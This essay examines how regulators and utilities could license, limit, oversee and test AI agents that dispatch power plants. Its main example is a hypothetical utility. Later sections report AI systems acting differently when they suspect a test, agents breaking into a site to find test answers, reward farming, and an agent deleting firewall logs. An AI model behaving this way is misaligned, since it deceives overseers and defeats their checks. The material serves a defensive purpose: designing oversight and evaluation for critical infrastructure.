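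A regulator can't review everything at once. Sledjeski's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure*, a paper from the research organization MITRE, suggests adapting established cybersecurity practice to decide which AI risks to address first if Congress decides to regulate. The paper focuses on functions whose loss would harm the country and calls for working closely with the federal agency responsible for each sector. On that approach, a regulator should require a licence for software that balances electricity supply and demand across an entire area before requiring one for software that schedules tree trimming.

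### Leaving the decision to the operator

Operators have a good claim to decide for themselves. Calder knows which of its lines overload in hot weather and how quickly its staff can take over, and it is responsible for the result. A general rule from Congress might suit a transmission company but make no sense for a water utility with hours of supply in its tanks.

Discretion works only if an operator knows what it has connected. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) warns that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are improving security monitoring in their operational systems. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, but his point holds regardless, because a board isn't really exercising discretion if it doesn't know which accounts can send commands.

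The larger problem is that other people bear much of the risk. Suppose a failure would cost Calder and its customers $10 million and neighboring areas $90 million. A board that counts only the $10 million will accept a chance of failure ten times higher than it should. The board also can't see whether its neighbors are buying the same model.

According to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, the lack of regulatory guidance makes companies hesitate to invest. A utility that buys an AI agent today might have to remove it if the rules change after the next election. A clear licence could therefore be worth more to a vendor than unwritten permission.

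### What voters say

Most American voters appear to want rules for AI but prefer safety standards to a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute recruited respondents through opt-in online panels, weighted the results to match the population, and gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

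Most of the policy questions made people choose between two positions:

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory standards, or a ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% to 21% |
| That ban, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% to 20% |

The ban in these questions would last only until research proved the more powerful systems safe. Support for it varied greatly with the alternative offered. Many people who choose a ban over no rules would apparently choose standards instead if they could. A legislator who cites only the 63 percent would therefore mislead colleagues about how popular a ban is.

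In the best-known result, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6 percent disagreed. This doesn't show support for a ban, because someone can want Calder to use its agent and also be able to turn it off. The question didn't specify how the switch would work. It also used an agree-or-disagree format with no competing policy, which tends to produce higher agreement than a forced choice.

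The results the AI Policy Institute reports are about advanced AI in general, so they don't show what voters think about a model that adjusts power plants. People might be stricter about a system that could cut off their electricity, or they might care more about the size of their bills. A state commission could ask residents about a specific connection and tell them the expected savings and the worst plausible outage.

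### Access, capability or possible harm

Any ban or licence needs a threshold. The threshold could depend on what the model can do, what access it has, or how much harm it could cause.

A capability threshold suits rules for developers because it applies to a model whichever customer uses it. It suits utilities poorly because the risk of a blackout also depends on what a system can control. A simple controller with authority over 2,000 megawatts can cause one, and even the most capable model can't control a generator without a connection to it. Capability still matters for isolation, because a stronger agent may escape a network that would have contained a weaker one.

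An access threshold is easier to apply because an auditor can inspect an account and see whether it can only read data or can also send commands. But a threshold based on access alone puts an agent that adjusts one 5-kilowatt battery in the same category as one that adjusts a large power plant. It can also miss a read-only forecasting system whose output goes straight into dispatch.

Regulators care about possible harm, but it is the hardest thing to measure. Calder's vendor would argue for a small estimate, and a neighboring utility might argue for a large one. The number of megawatts a system controls can serve as a rough substitute. A rule might require a license for any AI system that can change more than 100 megawatts in five minutes without approval, counting every site that runs the same model under the same vendor's control. If each site were counted separately, a vendor could stay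 below the threshold by splitting its business among 20 small utilities.

A sensible rule would start with access, which is easiest to check, and use megawatts to decide how strict the review should be. It would also need to treat a forecast as a command if it changes a plant's output without anyone reviewing it first.

### Who carries the duty and who inspects

Sector regulators can usually give orders to operators but not to their suppliers. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* points out that suppliers sell to all 16 sectors the US government designates as critical, while only a few of those sectors have regulators with enforceable rules. A duty on the operator, Calder, is therefore the quickest to impose. But Calder can't inspect the developer's training data or stop the developer from changing a hosted model.

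A duty on developers would cover those decisions, though it probably needs a new law. It would also miss some cases, since an operator might connect an open-weight model that its developer intended for office work. A regulator can solve part of the problem by forbidding operators to connect any model whose developer hasn't filed specified evidence and promised notice of changes. Developers that want the business will then have a reason to cooperate, even if the regulator has no direct power over them.

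Inspectors need to understand both infrastructure and AI models, and few agencies have both kinds of expertise. NERC's auditors know control centers, and government AI institutes know how to test models. A utility commission could accept a model review from an institute and use its own engineers to inspect the connection. An assessor whom the vendor chooses and pays would cost the public less but would have a reason to please the vendor. Many water systems are too small to have staff who could answer an inspector's questions. For them, a short list of products that an outside body has already reviewed may work better than individual licenses.

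### The options applied to four systems

The options differ most for systems that act on their own. The table compares the options for a next-day demand forecaster, a control-room adviser, Calder's agent and a machine-learning model that decides when to shut down a gas compressor station. The licence row assumes that the regulator requires only notification for low-risk uses.

| Rule | Forecaster, degree B | Adviser, degree C | Calder's agent, degree E | Shutdown model, degree E |
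|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on everything a broad definition calls AI | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Permanent ban on AI commands without approval | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| The same ban until safety is shown | Allowed | Allowed | Barred for now | Barred for now |
| Alrich's four rules | Allowed | Allowed | Only if a person decides | Barred |
| Bright-line criteria | Allowed | Allowed | Only if a person decides | Allowed if deterministic |
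| License for each use | Notice only | Notice or short review | Full review | Full review |
| Operator's discretion | Allowed | Allowed | Calder's board decides | The gas company decides |

For the forecaster, only the broad ban gives a clearly bad result. Staff have hours to correct its mistakes, so a regulator that required a full licence would spend its time on the wrong system. The adviser needs a little more attention because a dispatcher may act on its mistakes within minutes. With notice, the regulator would at least know which model is giving the advice.

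Calder's agent is the strongest candidate for a license. Leaving the decision to the operator would expose neighbors to a risk they never accepted, and a permanent ban would still apply if much better evidence arrived. Until a regulator has the staff to review such agents, it could let utilities use them as advisers but bar them from sending commands. Calder would lose little, since its existing software can relieve the overload. For open-ended control, a ban is the better rule for now, because without fixed limits nobody can set an upper limit on the possible harm, and a regulator has nothing definite to license.

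Requiring a person to approve each of the shutdown model's actions would be dangerous, because the pressure might rise faster than anyone could respond. Alrich's rules avoid this by leaving shutdowns to conventional devices. In the EU, such a model would be high-risk, and McCann FitzGerald expects the Act's exemption for narrow tasks to be of little use to systems that directly protect infrastructure.

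A regulator could also allow the model to trigger a shutdown but never to prevent one. If the model missed a danger, the conventional shutdown system would still work. If it raised a false alarm, customers might lose gas for a few hours. The same permission would be riskier on a transmission grid, where disconnecting a healthy line can start a cascade of outages.

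## Setting the limits of a permitted connection

If a regulator or Calder's board permits the agent, someone must still decide what it may read, which commands it may send and how large they can be. These limits determine how much damage a faulty agent can do. Engineers can enforce most of them outside the model, so the limits still apply when the model is wrong or an attacker has manipulated it.

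### What nine agencies advise

The main official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the joint guidance that also matches AI uses to the Purdue levels. The nine agencies behind it come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They set out four principles:

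1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how developers can build it securely, and train staff to check its output.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task. An operator should first ask whether an established tool would do, and then deal with data security, vendors and integration.
3. Establish governance and assurance. This means assigning responsibility, fitting AI into existing security rules, and testing it away from live equipment first.
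4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that staff can monitor the system and can bypass or replace it when it fails.

Under the second principle, Calder's board would have to explain why its existing dispatch software isn't enough.

CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the operator pushes data out of the OT network, so the AI system has no standing access to it. They urge caution with AI that directly controls equipment, because a problem can escalate before staff notice, and advise operators to limit such control unless a person is in the loop. They also warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions." Calder's agent is a borderline case because relieving an overload is a routine part of dispatch, but an overloaded line can sag low enough to injure someone or start a fire.

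The guidance is voluntary and doesn't override existing requirements, though a regulator could copy parts of it into a license.

Later advice on AI agents is stricter. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. The advice is mainly about agents in IT networks, but it is also meant for infrastructure companies. A board that lets an agent send commands to power plants would be going against this advice and should record its reasons.

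### Bounded deployment

Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for an AI system whose operator has deliberately limited its authority, connectivity and consequence radius (how far the damage from a failure can spread). Calder's agent, for example, might control the output of six named plants, connect through a single gateway, and have a consequence radius of 150 megawatts. An operator can set such limits with narrow permissions, controlled access to tools, isolation from other systems, a way to undo changes, and steps that require a person's approval.

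The CSIRO researchers want bounded deployment to be the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions. They also list its architecture as an open research problem, so a utility shouldn't expect to buy a proven design. But engineers were using most of the parts, such as one-way links, command filters and rate limits, long before language models existed.

### Data direction

The safest link carries data out of the control network and lets nothing back in. Engineers can enforce this with a data diode, a device whose hardware passes data in only one direction, so a wrong setting can't open a return path. An attacker who takes over the developer's servers can then corrupt the AI system's output but can't use that link to reach the energy management system. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners,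 describes one such arrangement, in which the operator copies its data archive through a one-way link to a buffer network and outside systems query the copy.

A one-way link works well at degrees B and C, where the AI system only has to read data and show its results on a separate screen. It requires some hardware, and the receiving side can't ask the sender to repeat lost data. It also can't stop a dispatcher from reading a wrong recommendation on the separate screen and typing it into the EMS.

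At degrees D and E, the agent's proposals have to get back into the OT network. The NCSC advises that every connection should start from inside that network. Calder's gateway could contact the agent every five minutes, send the line readings and collect a proposal, so Calder wouldn't need an open port that outsiders could attack. But the reply would still contain commands, so this design wouldn't protect Calder from its own agent. Adding a second diode for the return path doesn't solve the problem. The NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern" if software on the protected side has to process the untrusted content.

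The CIP standards already require Calder to document a reason for each link across its perimeter, but a documented link can still carry a bad command.

### Permitted commands

The gateway should accept only commands on a short list. Calder's list might let the agent change the output of six named plants and do nothing else. The agent then couldn't open a breaker, alter a relay setting or raise its own limits, whatever it concluded about the overload. Some firewalls can distinguish a request to read a value from a command to change one. The gateway can also check the new value and reject, for example, an instruction to produce 4,000 megawatts at a plant rated for 400.

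A short list of permitted plants blocks some useful actions. If relieving an overloaded line requires a plant that isn't on the list, the agent can only report that it has no permitted solution. Inspecting encrypted traffic also adds a security risk. The firewall has to decrypt the commands first, so an attacker who takes it over may be able to read or alter them.

Lists also go out of date. Suppose the owner of one of the six plants replaces a gas turbine with a battery. The turbine took minutes to change its output by 50 megawatts, but the battery can do it in under a second. The command is still on the list, but its effect on the grid is now much more sudden.

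The Australian Signals Directorate also warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only at startup. If Calder withdrew a permission at noon, the agent could keep using it until the next restart. The gateway should therefore check the agent's permissions each time a command arrives.

### Size and rate limits

Suppose the gateway lets the agent shift at most 50 megawatts in each five-minute interval, meaning that it can lower some plants by up to 50 in total and raise others by up to 50. Suppose also that staff need 15 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent. A faulty agent can then send three bad commands:

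largest shift = 50 MW × (15 minutes / 5 minutes) = 150 MW

The worst case for the balance of supply and demand is that the agent lowers output every time it adjusts a plant, which leaves Calder 150 megawatts short. Calder holds 500 megawatts of reserve, so it can cover the loss with 350 to spare.

The 15 minutes must allow for containing the fault as well as spotting it. Thapa and colleagues argue that the useful measure is the time from the first unsafe action until staff have contained the danger. At Calder, it might take five minutes for the next readings to arrive and show something wrong. A dispatcher might then need four minutes to check another meter, three to get a decision, and three to cut the agent off and confirm that the plants no longer respond to it. If any of these steps takes a minute longer, a fourth command goes out and the shift reaches 200 megawatts.

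The total grows with slower detection and with more agents:

| Agents with the same fault | Time to stop them | Largest shift | Share of a 500 MW reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 150 MW | 30% |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 300 MW | 60% |
| 1 | 60 minutes | 600 MW | 120% |
| 4 | 15 minutes | 600 MW | 120% |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 1,200 MW | 240% |

The four agents might belong to Calder and three neighbors that pool their reserves and use the same model. Each agent would still be within its own limit.

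Calder also needs its reserve for other failures. If a 400-megawatt plant trips while the agent is misbehaving, the shortfall is 550 megawatts, more than the reserve can cover. A cautious regulator would therefore compare the agent's 150 megawatts with the 100 megawatts of reserve left after the plant trips. To stay within 100, Calder would have to cut the limit to about 33 megawatts per interval.

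These calculations depend on how fast staff react, which is hard to guarantee in a storm, but Calder can remove that dependence with a cumulative limit. Once the agent has moved generation 100 megawatts away from the last plan a dispatcher approved, the gateway rejects further changes until a dispatcher resets the limit. Even if nobody notices a fault for an hour, the shift can't exceed 100 megawatts. Four utilities that share a reserve would each need a limit of 25 megawatts to keep the same total. However, the agent may stop helping just when conditions are changing fastest. Dispatchers might also start resetting the limit without checking, which would defeat its purpose.

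### Checks by separate conventional software

A limit in megawatts protects the area's overall balance but not any particular line. Suppose Calder's agent confuses the western and eastern plants, so its 50-megawatt shift adds 30 megawatts to the overloaded line instead of removing them. Each command is within the limit, and none uses the reserve, because total generation stays the same. But three of them raise the flow from 525 to 615 megawatts on a line rated for 500.

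A line is safe from this mistake only if it starts with at least 90 megawatts of spare capacity. A line closer to the western plant might need more.

The remedy is a separate, conventional program that predicts the flow a command would cause on every important line before the gateway passes the command on. For the first wrong command, it would predict 555 megawatts on the overloaded line.

The program should reject any command that would push a line over its limit or make an existing overload worse. It shouldn't require every line to end up within its limit, or it would reject a command that reduced an overload by lowering the flow from 525 to 505. It should also repeat the calculation for the sudden loss of each important line, since a flow that is safe now might not be safe after a neighboring line fails.

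Google's data-center cooling system had a similar check. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) notes that the 2024 ISO and IEC technical report on AI and functional safety also covers non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests having a second AI agent check new tasks against policy. That might catch some problems, but conventional software is better for checking line flows, because the calculation is well understood and a second model could make the same mistake as the first.

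Calder's EMS probably contains most of the software already. The main drawbacks are that the software has to be connected to the gateway and that the program will reject some harmless commands.

The check can fail if it relies on the same bad data as the agent. Suppose a faulty meter shows 425 megawatts on a line carrying 525. The program predicts that the line will carry 455 megawatts after the wrong command, so it allows the command. The EMS's estimate of the network is therefore a better input than a single reading, because it is made by comparing many meters. The program also needs an up-to-date map of the network.

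### Four ways to keep people involved

Sharma and Pursiainen describe four modes of human oversight. The last column matches them to the A-to-F scale.

| Mode | What the person does | Example uses | Closest degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, or human out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing load within milliseconds | E, without live supervision |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance, steady operation | E, with live supervision |
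| Human in the loop | Approves high-impact actions before they happen | Restoring service after an outage | D |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and the point at which people take over | Crises and disaster recovery | Any, since people set the limits in advance |

A license should state whether Calder's agent must wait for a person's approval before acting (a person in the loop) or may act unless a person stops it (a person on the loop), because a vendor could describe either arrangement as "human oversight".

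*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the term "AI-in-the-loop" for systems like those at degree C. The main danger with these systems is that the person misreads the advice or trusts it too much. When the AI system drives the decisions, the main danger is that it takes a wrong action.

Sharma and Pursiainen expect operators to switch between modes as conditions change. Calder might let its agent act under supervision on a quiet afternoon, and have the gateway limit it to giving advice once alarms exceed 20 in five minutes. The idea is sensible, but the paper is a proposal based on earlier literature, mostly about robots and other physical systems, and it didn't test the modes in a control room.

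The person who approves an agent's commands may not be the right person to oversee it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a distinction between a person in the loop, who helps produce the decision, and an overseer, who stands outside the process and can correct it. On that view, a dispatcher who approves 50-megawatt shifts is part of the system under review, so Calder would also need someone else, such as an engineer who reviews the agent's logs each week.

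### When human approval is real

If an agent asks for approval every five minutes and each request takes two minutes to check properly, the dispatcher spends 24 minutes of every hour on the agent. If four lines are overloaded and the agent asks about each one separately, the checks would take 96 minutes an hour. One dispatcher can't do that, so most requests would either lapse or be approved without any thought.

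*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Anchoring makes this worse, because people are more likely to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it before forming their own. The paper's main argument is that oversight makes people worse at overseeing, because those who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at the tasks they would need to understand to catch its mistakes.

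Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite about agents comes from software developers, who have to review long and varied output. A request to move 50 megawatts from one plant to another is easier to check, so approval may well work better in a control room on a quiet day, though it is unlikely to work during an alarm flood.

Alrich's rules against deadlines and compulsory acceptance would help make approval more than a formality. The dispatcher also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the EMS's prediction of line flows, and enough recent practice at dispatch to recognize a bad proposal.

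A screen that shows the line flows first and the agent's proposal a moment later gives the dispatcher a chance to form an independent view. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence than the line flows, because agents can give misleading accounts of why they acted.

Asking for approval less often is probably the most useful step. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the agencies' May 2026 guidance as recommending human approval for actions "where the cost of error is high". Calder could require approval only for changes above 20 megawatts or changes that affect a line above 90 percent of its limit. If one command in ten qualifies, the dispatcher gets about 29 requests a day, or one every 50 minutes, instead of 288. The remaining commands would be at degree E and would need a cumulative limit, or the agent could make a large change in small steps without asking anyone.

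Approval records alone don't show whether dispatchers are checking the agent's proposals. If dispatchers approve 999 of 1,000 requests, the agent may be excellent, or the dispatchers may have stopped reading. Calder can find out by planting wrong proposals, which the gateway would block even if a dispatcher approved them. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with fake images of weapons. If dispatchers refuse only 12 of 20 planted errors, Calder should expect them to miss about 40 percent of similar real ones.

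People in the industry already expect to relax the approval requirement. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) "wholeheartedly" supports a human in the loop for the energy industry, but expects to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows. If that confidence comes from requests that people approved without reading, it is a bad reason to move an agent from degree D to E.

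### Logging under a distinct identity

Zero trust already calls for the agent to have its own account, and its name should appear in the logs. CISA and ASD's ACSC want an AI system's identity to be distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. If the agent logs in with a dispatcher's account, an investigator can't tell which of them lowered the western plant's output, and Calder can't block the agent without locking out the dispatcher.

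For each command, Calder should record the readings the agent received, its proposal, the model version, the result of the line check, the name of anyone who approved it, and how the plant responded. Even at 105,000 commands a year, these records would take up little space, but the agent's written reasoning is much bulkier. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that logs of such reasoning are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes them hard to search for useful information.

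A log is of little use if the agent can alter it. The Directorate gives the example of an agent with broad permissions that installs a security patch and also deletes the firewall logs because a malicious insider asked it to. The gateway should therefore store Calder's logs on a machine the agent cannot write to.

A distinct identity can also mislead an investigator. If an attacker tricks the agent into sending a harmful command, the log will correctly show that a trusted account sent it, and the entry may look normal. The investigator can discover the trick only if Calder also kept a record of what the agent had read before sending the command.

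### Contract terms with the vendor

Some risks are out of the gateway's reach, such as a developer using Calder's data to train its next model. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to negotiate terms that cover:

- what AI features the product contains and where the models run;
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- how the vendor may store and use operational data, including for training;
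- whether the product can run on the operator's premises or without constant internet access;
- the operator's control over turning AI features on and off.

The agencies warn that data such as voltage readings may persist longer if a developer trains a model on it. The right to turn features off matters most when AI arrives in a routine update. Calder should also insist that the vendor can't change the agent's limits remotely and must get matching promises from the developer.

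A large transmission company can probably get most of these terms if it is willing to pay for them. A rural cooperative may have to accept the vendor's standard contract, but it can make up for some of the missing terms by allowing less access, for example by keeping the product at degree B behind a one-way link.

Even a good contract may not protect Calder. A vendor can't notify Calder of a flaw that the developer hasn't disclosed to the vendor, and compensation paid a year later won't prevent a blackout.

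## Testing before connection and after each model update

Limits on commands cap the damage a mistake can do, but Calder still needs to know how often its agent makes mistakes. It can test the agent in stages, giving it real authority only at the end. The strength of the evidence depends mostly on how long the tests run, what conditions they include, and whether the model stays the same.

### Four stages of testing

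Calder would start with simulation. Engineers replay a past overload, the agent proposes a shift, and power-flow software calculates what that shift would have done. The calculation is needed because the recorded readings reflect what the dispatcher chose at the time. Engineers can also invent events, such as a storm that takes out three lines, a meter stuck at 425 megawatts, a forged vendor advisory, or an overload that no permitted command can relieve.

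A language model's answers vary, so testers have to run each case many times. An agent that fails a particular case 5 percent of the time still has a 36 percent chance of passing it 20 times in a row. Calder would need 59 clean runs to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate on that case is below 5 percent. Famous events make poor test cases because reports on them, such as the official report on the 2003 blackout, were probably in the model's training data. Simulation can expose dangerous behavior inexpensively, but it can't reveal errors in the simulator's map of the network or test events that nobody thought to include.

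The next stage uses real equipment in a laboratory. A fast simulator feeds realistic signals to a gateway and plant controllers, and the agent sends them commands. Engineers can see whether the gateway rejects an order for 4,000 megawatts, and what a controller does if the developer's server takes 40 seconds to answer. Because a laboratory holds only a few devices, these tests reveal little about how hundreds of them behave together. They also reveal nothing about how dispatchers perform when they are tired.

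Then the agent runs beside the staff, receiving live readings but unable to act on them. Calder logs each proposal and compares it with what the dispatcher did. When they differ, the agent may be right, so conventional software should calculate the result of both choices. Dispatchers shouldn't see the proposals at first, or they may copy them. This stage exposes the agent to the faulty data that simulations tend to leave out. But the agent's proposals never change the grid, so Calder can't learn whether its agent and a neighbor's would keep reversing each other's changes.

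Limited live use can show that. Calder might let the agent change one plant's output by up to 10 megawatts on weekday afternoons while an engineer watches, then add plants one at a time. But if staff switch the agent off whenever a storm approaches, even a long trial will provide no evidence of how it handles storms.

### Scores on simulated grids

Researchers have tested AI on simulated grids for years, mostly using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to improve its score. The best-known tests come from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of contests held between 2019 and 2023 using the Grid2Op software framework. Each controller had to keep a simulated grid running as demand and generation changed, mainly by switching lines and rearranging connections inside substations.

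*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared several controllers on the 14-substation grid from the first contest. Each scenario has 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days. The controllers included DQN and PPO, which are standard reinforcement learning methods, and AlphaZero, which was originally built for board games and searches through sequences of moves before choosing one.

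| Controller | Average survival, out of 28 days |
|---|---|
| DQN | 0.3 days |
| No action at all | 2.9 days |
| PPO, adjusting generators | 5.8 days |
| PPO, switching lines and substations | 11.3 days |
| PPO, trained in stages | 14.3 days |
| PPO, refined and combined with expert rules | 25.7 days |
| AlphaZero-style search | 26.0 days |
| AlphaZero-style search, rewarded only for survival | 27.6 days |

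The DQN controller did worse than no controller. The best controller kept the simulated grid running 98.43 percent of the time, which Zetto and colleagues describe as effectively solving this benchmark. A grid company would judge that score differently, because if the failed runs ended halfway through on average, about 3 percent of the simulated months ended in failure, or roughly one every two and a half years. The score also slightly overstates performance, because it averages the peak scores from four training runs.

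These figures don't transfer directly to a real network, which can have thousands of nodes and doesn't normally collapse within three days if nobody acts. The comparison between methods is more useful. PPO lasted about twice as long when it could switch lines and substations as when it could only adjust generators. Calder's agent is only allowed to adjust generators, because its list of permitted commands excludes opening breakers. A vendor could therefore advertise a high contest score that depends on commands its customer would never allow.

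Contest scores also need to be defined, because papers use different scales. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a scale on which −100 means an immediate blackout, 0 matches a controller that does nothing, 80 means finishing the scenario safely, and 100 also requires perfect energy savings. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) uses a version in which 100 means cutting costs by 80 percent compared with doing nothing. It also warns of "reward farming", in which an agent raises its training score but does badly on things the score leaves out. For example, a controller rewarded only for survival isn't trained to keep costs down. Calder should test its agent on measures that its training didn't reward.

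Conventional methods remain competitive. According to *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), an advanced expert system built on engineers' rules came second in the 2021 competition. Successful entries usually combined such rules with a learned agent and simulated each action before taking it. Most intervened only when the grid was in danger. A vendor should have to show results for the same agent with and without the rules and the simulator, since these may account for much of its performance.

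Tests of language models are newer and mostly cover single decisions. *Grid-Agent* (2025) combines language models with numerical solvers to fix violations on small standard test networks, and describes the work as exploratory. The broadest test is *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), which covers 41 kinds of task, including relay settings, dispatch and restoring service after a fault. The agent submits a structured answer, and a program recalculates the physics and lists any violations. The program does not consider the agent's explanation, so a persuasive argument cannot earn credit for an unsafe setting.

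The strongest of the three agents in the main evaluation scored close to the maximum, while one that used a smaller open model did worse. High scores on compact problems are encouraging, but a test on which the best agents score near the maximum can't show which of them is safer. Trashchenkov doesn't present the benchmark as a measure of industrial competence, and none of its checks yet uses a full grid simulator.

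The benchmark's quality control is worth copying. When every agent failed the same task, Trashchenkov suspected an error in the task or the checking program, and this led him to a hidden bug. The benchmark also runs agents where they can't reach the answers, because telling them not to look doesn't prevent them from doing so. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in search of answers to a test.

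Neither kind of test fully covers Calder's agent. The contests test long sequences of decisions, but mostly with narrow controllers trained for that one job, while Trashchenkov's benchmark tests general-purpose models on one decision at a time. A good score on either doesn't show how a language model would perform after a month of adjusting power plants every five minutes.

### How much a clean record proves

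Suppose the agent has made n decisions without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. At 288 decisions a day, 30,000 faultless decisions take about 104 days and show only that the failure rate is below 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The system could still fail about every 35 days. To show that it fails less than once every ten years, Calder would need about 3.15 million faultless decisions, which would take 30 years.

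Deciding more often doesn't help. An agent that acted every minute would make 30,000 decisions in 21 days, but a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 decisions would then mean one failure a week. In either case, a trial with no failures rules out only failures that would happen more than three times, on average, over the length of the trial. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so Calder would need 165 days instead of 104 to support the same claim.

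The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The failure rate stays constant, and one failure doesn't make another more likely.
- Conditions during the trial match those in later use.
- Somebody notices every failure.
- The agent and everything it depends on stay the same.

The assumption about conditions is the least realistic. A 104-day trial that starts in March misses both the summer peak and the ice storms. To show that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100 severe storms, Calder would need 300 storms without a failure, which would take 6,000 years at one storm every 20 years. A simulator can produce 300 storms in a day, but if they all use the same model of how ice brings down lines, an error in that model affects every result.

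Failures can also go unnoticed. If the agent shifts 50 megawatts the wrong way on a quiet night, nothing overloads and nobody complains. Calder should therefore define what counts as a failure before the trial starts. It might include any proposal that would worsen an overload or push a line past its limit under the day's heaviest flows, even if the gateway blocked it.

### How limits shorten the proof

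Limits outside the model reduce the amount of evidence needed from the agent's own record. Suppose the 104-day trial shows that the agent sends a dangerous command less than once in 35 days, and the gateway then blocks all 3,000 different dangerous commands that engineers send it in a laboratory. By the same formula, the gateway lets through fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a dangerous command reaches a plant less than once in 35,000 days, or about 95 years. Showing this from the agent's record alone would take a trial of about 285 years.

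Confidence in the combined result is somewhat below 95 percent, because either bound could be wrong. The result also doesn't hold if a bad meter gives both the agent and the gateway wrong readings, or if the 3,000 commands don't resemble the agent's real mistakes. Calder can reduce this last problem by including the worst proposals the agent made while it had no authority.

### Retesting after an update

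The 3/n formula applies only if every decision comes from the same system. A new model version may fail in different situations, so the count restarts at zero with each update. If a developer replaces its model every three months, each version builds up a record of at most about 91 days. Even after running the agent for 20 years, Calder could not rule out a failure rate of one a month from live experience with any single version.

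An update can make a model safer or more dangerous. In AISI's simulated scenarios, for example, Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. So a regulator can't assume that the next version will be at least as safe as the last.

Calder can reuse its 10,000 stored situations by giving them to both the old and new versions and having engineers examine every case in which the proposals differ by more than a few megawatts. If the new version is not worse in any of them, it is probably worse in fewer than 3 in 10,000 similar situations. Calder should add new cases for each update, because the developer may have trained the new model on earlier requests.

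The amount of retesting should depend on the change. Edits to a prompt or a set of manuals count as changes too, even though the configuration record that CIP requires can omit them.

| What changed | Reasonable minimum before full live use |
|---|---|
| The model | All four stages, starting with stored situations |
| The prompt, manuals or data sources | Stored situations, then a period without authority |
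| The plants the agent may command | Laboratory test of the new plant's controls, then small live commands |
| The gateway's software | The full set of dangerous test commands |

Calder needs the old version to keep working while it tests the new one. If the developer withdraws the old version early, the safe choice is to run on conventional dispatch until the tests are finished. Delaying an urgent security fix also carries a risk, so Calder could install the fix at once but return the agent to an advisory role until the updated version passes the tests.

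### Models that recognize a test

Honest mistakes, such as misreading a line limit, don't depend on whether anyone is watching, but deliberate misbehavior might. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, even a million clean test decisions can't show whether it will misbehave when it thinks the commands are real.

Developers have some evidence that models notice tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The judge found this in 43 percent of transcripts from automated behavior audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

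cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes what the model does. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take more risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation. Until someone separates the two explanations, a utility shouldn't treat a low rate of misbehavior in tests as the rate it will get in use.

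Running the agent on live readings without giving it control is more convincing than a simulation because the data is real. But a capable model could still infer that it has no control. If it proposes lowering the western plant's output five times and the plant never responds, the simplest explanation is that nobody is carrying out its commands. Conversely, a configuration error could connect a test agent to live systems, as happened in Anthropic's security tests.

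Limits that the agent can't change therefore protect better against deliberate misbehavior, because they work whatever the agent believes about its situation. Calder can add evidence about the model itself, but the developer holds most of it.

### What METR could and couldn't confirm

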